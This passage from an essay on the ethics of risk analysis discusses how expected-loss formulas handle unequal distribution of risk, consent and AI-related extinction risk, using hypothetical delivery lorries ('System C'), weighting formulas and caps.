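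*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) points out that the EU leaves risk assessments mainly to the companies themselves, although they have a stake in the results. Ziosi and colleagues list affected members of the public among those who should help define acceptable risk for the most advanced systems.

Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) argue in *Beyond the Triplet* that engineering risk analysis is a political practice, with AI as their main example. An analyst's choices about which losses to count, whose losses to count, and over what period affect who gets protection. In their view, even the word "risk" can favour industry, because calling a danger a risk invites a long analysis while the danger stays in place.

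They would keep probabilities and Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, and add questions about who bears the harm and who benefits, how the harm develops over time, whether people consented or have any control, and kinds of harm that nobody can yet list. The last seems the hardest to put into practice. An analyst could answer the others for System C in an afternoon, and the answers would immediately show what is wrong with it.

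The political decision is whether to report ten deaths among 10 million customers and residents or ten among 10,000 residents. Troxell and colleagues deny that this makes the numbers themselves a matter of opinion. The lorries kill ten people a year whatever anyone thinks of the delivery company.

### Weights, caps and separate totals

Defenders of probability times magnitude can accept much of this and change the calculation. One method is to give more weight to people who are worse off. Weighting people's final well-being isn't enough, as Stefánsson points out, because such a formula is still about results. The ten people who die because of C are no worse off than the ten who die because of A, unless they were poorer or sicker to begin with. The weight has to apply to people's chances. For example, an analyst could raise each person's probability of death to the power 1.1 before adding:

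weighted risk = p₁^1.1 + p₂^1.1 + … + pₙ^1.1

| | Expected deaths | Weighted risk |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 2.5 |
| System C | 10 | 5.0 |
| One person with a 0.9 risk | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 100 people with a 0.01 risk each | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 neighbours with a 0.001 risk each | 10 | 5.0 |

C is now twice as bad as A. Under the formula, it is better to spread the risk over a hundred people when that adds a tenth of a death, and to send in the repairman when sparing him would add nine. Many people would agree, but these results depend on the power. At 1.5, C is about 32 times as bad as A, and the formula implies that the managers should release the gas and kill about ten neighbours to spare one repairman.

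Another repair is to cap individual risk. C would fail this test because its residents' risk is ten times the British regulator's upper limit. The company could comply by sending the lorries through ten districts instead of one. Each of 100,000 people would then face a 1 in 10,000 risk, and ten would still die every year on average. Spreading the risk this way is fairer, but regulators would need a separate limit on total expected deaths.

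The simplest fix is to report separate totals for each group, much as Kaplan and Garrick keep deaths and lost property separate. C's report would list ten deaths and almost no benefit for the district; for everyone else, it would list no deaths and a large benefit. A reader can then judge whether the exchange is fair. Someone still has to choose the groups, as in worst-group training, and a poor choice can hide as much as a single total does. If nearly all the victims were children, a figure for the whole district would understate the risk to children.

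Together, these methods answer most objections about how a risk is distributed, but they do not capture how people came to bear it. Suppose one district voted to accept the lorries in return for a new hospital, while another was given the same kind of hospital but learned about the lorries when they arrived. The probabilities, deaths and benefits are identical, so any formula based only on them gives both districts the same score.

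An analyst could list "exposed without consent" as a further loss and give it a price. But then a company could ignore people's refusal whenever its profits exceeded the price, which is what a right to refuse is supposed to prevent. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that even if outcomes are defined broadly enough to include violated rights, they leave out the moral character of taking the risk. The best defence of the formula probably gives it a smaller role. Governments can first settle which risks companies may impose, and on whom, and then use expected loss to choose among the permitted options. The formula would no longer decide whether a risk is acceptable.

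### A loss that everyone bears

Human extinction would be perfectly equal by either standard, since everyone would have the same chance of dying and meet the same end. It may therefore seem to avoid these problems, but it is also the extreme case of Keeney's conflict, because the risks are equal and completely correlated, and the result is the greatest possible catastrophe.

Extinction would kill everyone, but the young would lose more years of life. A 1% chance of extinction reduces the life expectancy of a child with 70 years left by 0.7 years, and that of an 80-year-old with 10 years left by 0.1 years. Suppose the AI system that created this risk also provided medicine that added six months to the life of everyone who could get it. An 80-year-old who got the medicine would gain about 0.4 years on balance. The child would lose 0.2 years with the medicine and 0.7 without it. Older people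 in rich countries could therefore sensibly accept a gamble that was bad for most of the world's children.

The benefits could be very unequal too. An investor in the company and a farmer who never uses AI would face the same chance of dying, but only the investor would become rich if all went well. Under Hansson's rule, the company would have to show that the farmer got a fair share of the advantages. Cheap medicine or a share of the profits might reach everyone, but a promise to provide them later would be worth little to people who had already borne the risk.

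Consent is harder to obtain for a risk of extinction than for System C. The delivery company could ask 10,000 residents, and anyone who objected could move away. Nobody can move away from a risk to the whole world, and requiring unanimous agreement would give each of 8 billion people a veto. A patient whom AI might cure could also use that veto against a delay. Governments could settle the matter by voting, as they do with other shared dangers, but children and future generations can't vote.
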